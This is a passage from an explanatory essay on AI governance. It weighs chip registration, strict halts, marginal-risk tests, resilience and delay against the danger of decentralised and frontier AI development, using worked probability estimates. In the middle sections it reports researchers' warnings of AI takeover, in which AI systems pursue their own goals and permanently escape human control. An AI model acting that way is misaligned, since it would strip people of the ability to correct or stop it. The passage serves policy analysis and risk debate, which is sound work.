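But that organisation would first have to gather the missing chips under its control. A single H100 would take 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a register can miss thousands of owners with one or two chips each without much danger from pre-training.

Companies, cloud providers and some university laboratories would have to register their chips and admit inspectors. Some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored data centre, though they would still own them and could use them remotely.

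Registration is the easiest of these rules to enforce and holds up best when some people evade it. It doesn't affect home fine-tuning and doesn't by itself forbid any training, so a government would still need limits on what people may do with registered chips and a way to check their use.

### Whether a single failure would be too many

Scher and colleagues want strict limits because they think one failure could be irreversible. They write that the creation of superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They believe humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police states, but not AI systems that permanently took control.

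They contrast this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues consider the creation of even one superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so a similar record would be a failure. In the earlier formula, p would be close to 1, and 20 violators able to build such a system would be as bad as 1,000.

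Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a similar warning in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and a person would have no more chance of stopping them than of stopping the American military. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

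Christiano was speaking for himself, and these are personal judgements rather than measurements. His warning also concerns the leading companies, not people with gaming cards. He wants companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks better security would take at least a matter of months, possibly six to 12, and that he admits few people share his view.

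Theft would also affect small groups, because a leaked training method could reduce the computation everyone needs. That is a reason to secure the leading laboratories, but not to police hobbyists.

Other researchers judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do. Kryś and colleagues recommend this test for decentralised AI. They say governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays far behind the leading models and society can develop adequate defences. By this test, another fine-tuned copy of a weak model adds little risk when a stronger model is free to download.

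The test has a weakness when models improve in small steps. If ten successive models each made a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed, no single release would look alarming. Together they would make success

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as likely. A government that uses marginal risk should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed starting point.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a range of defences and argue that the most neglected of them, resilience, must become central. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and could include faster repair of software flaws or better preparation for epidemics.

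Better defences lower p rather than the number of violators. With the invented figures, 20 violators who each carry a 1% risk produce an 18% chance of serious harm. If defences cut each person's risk to 0.01%, the chance would be about 10% even with 1,000 unrestricted people, and 0.2% if the rule were also in place. Nobody has shown that defences can reduce the danger a hundredfold, but unlike a training rule, they would also protect against attackers who use existing models or go undetected.

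Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies favour the attacker. They give biological weapons as a possible example, because an attack may be cheap and defending against it infeasible. Even where defenders can eventually win, as they might by fixing all important software, attackers may have better tools for a while.

The two sides also disagree about how soon AI might exceed human control. Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI progress is as general as such forecasts suggest. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers. This is useful evidence about those agents but limited evidence about the next generation, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests.

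Resilience seems the better main strategy for harms that people can recover from, such as most cyberattacks. It is much less convincing for a takeover, because people might be unable to recover from one. Engineered diseases fall in between, because vaccines and detection help but may come too late for many people.

### What a delay is worth

A rule that people eventually evade may still be useful if it gives others time to prepare. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, but they accept that even a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slower change can provide valuable time, although they object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake.

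Time alone doesn't reduce the danger. Suppose that 20 violators remain and each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm every year. Over five years, the chance of at least one such harm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If defences improve enough to halve each violator's risk every year, the five-year figure falls to 32%, and later years add little to it. A delay therefore helps most when people use the time to repair software, develop vaccines or learn how to control more capable systems.

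Rahman thinks the draft treaty would in practice slow progress in AI rather than stop it. After corresponding with some of the treaty's drafters, he assumed that training methods would become 1.5 times as efficient each year under the treaty, instead of about three times. A hundredfold fall in the computation needed for a given capability would then take

ln 100 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 11 years,

instead of a little over four. People with ordinary hardware would still reach the capability in the end, but society would have seven more years to prepare. The slower rate is an assumption about a treaty that no government has adopted, and much of the slowdown would come from its restrictions on research, not from limits on who may train.

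Restrictions also delay benefits, mostly for those who obey them. A medical researcher might wait years for permission, while a violator waits only until the hardware becomes affordable. The draft treaty partly addresses this by allowing exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology.

How long a delay lasts depends mainly on the most capable developer that keeps going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Volunteer networks are even further behind, so restricting them would lengthen the delay only if governments had already stopped the larger developers.
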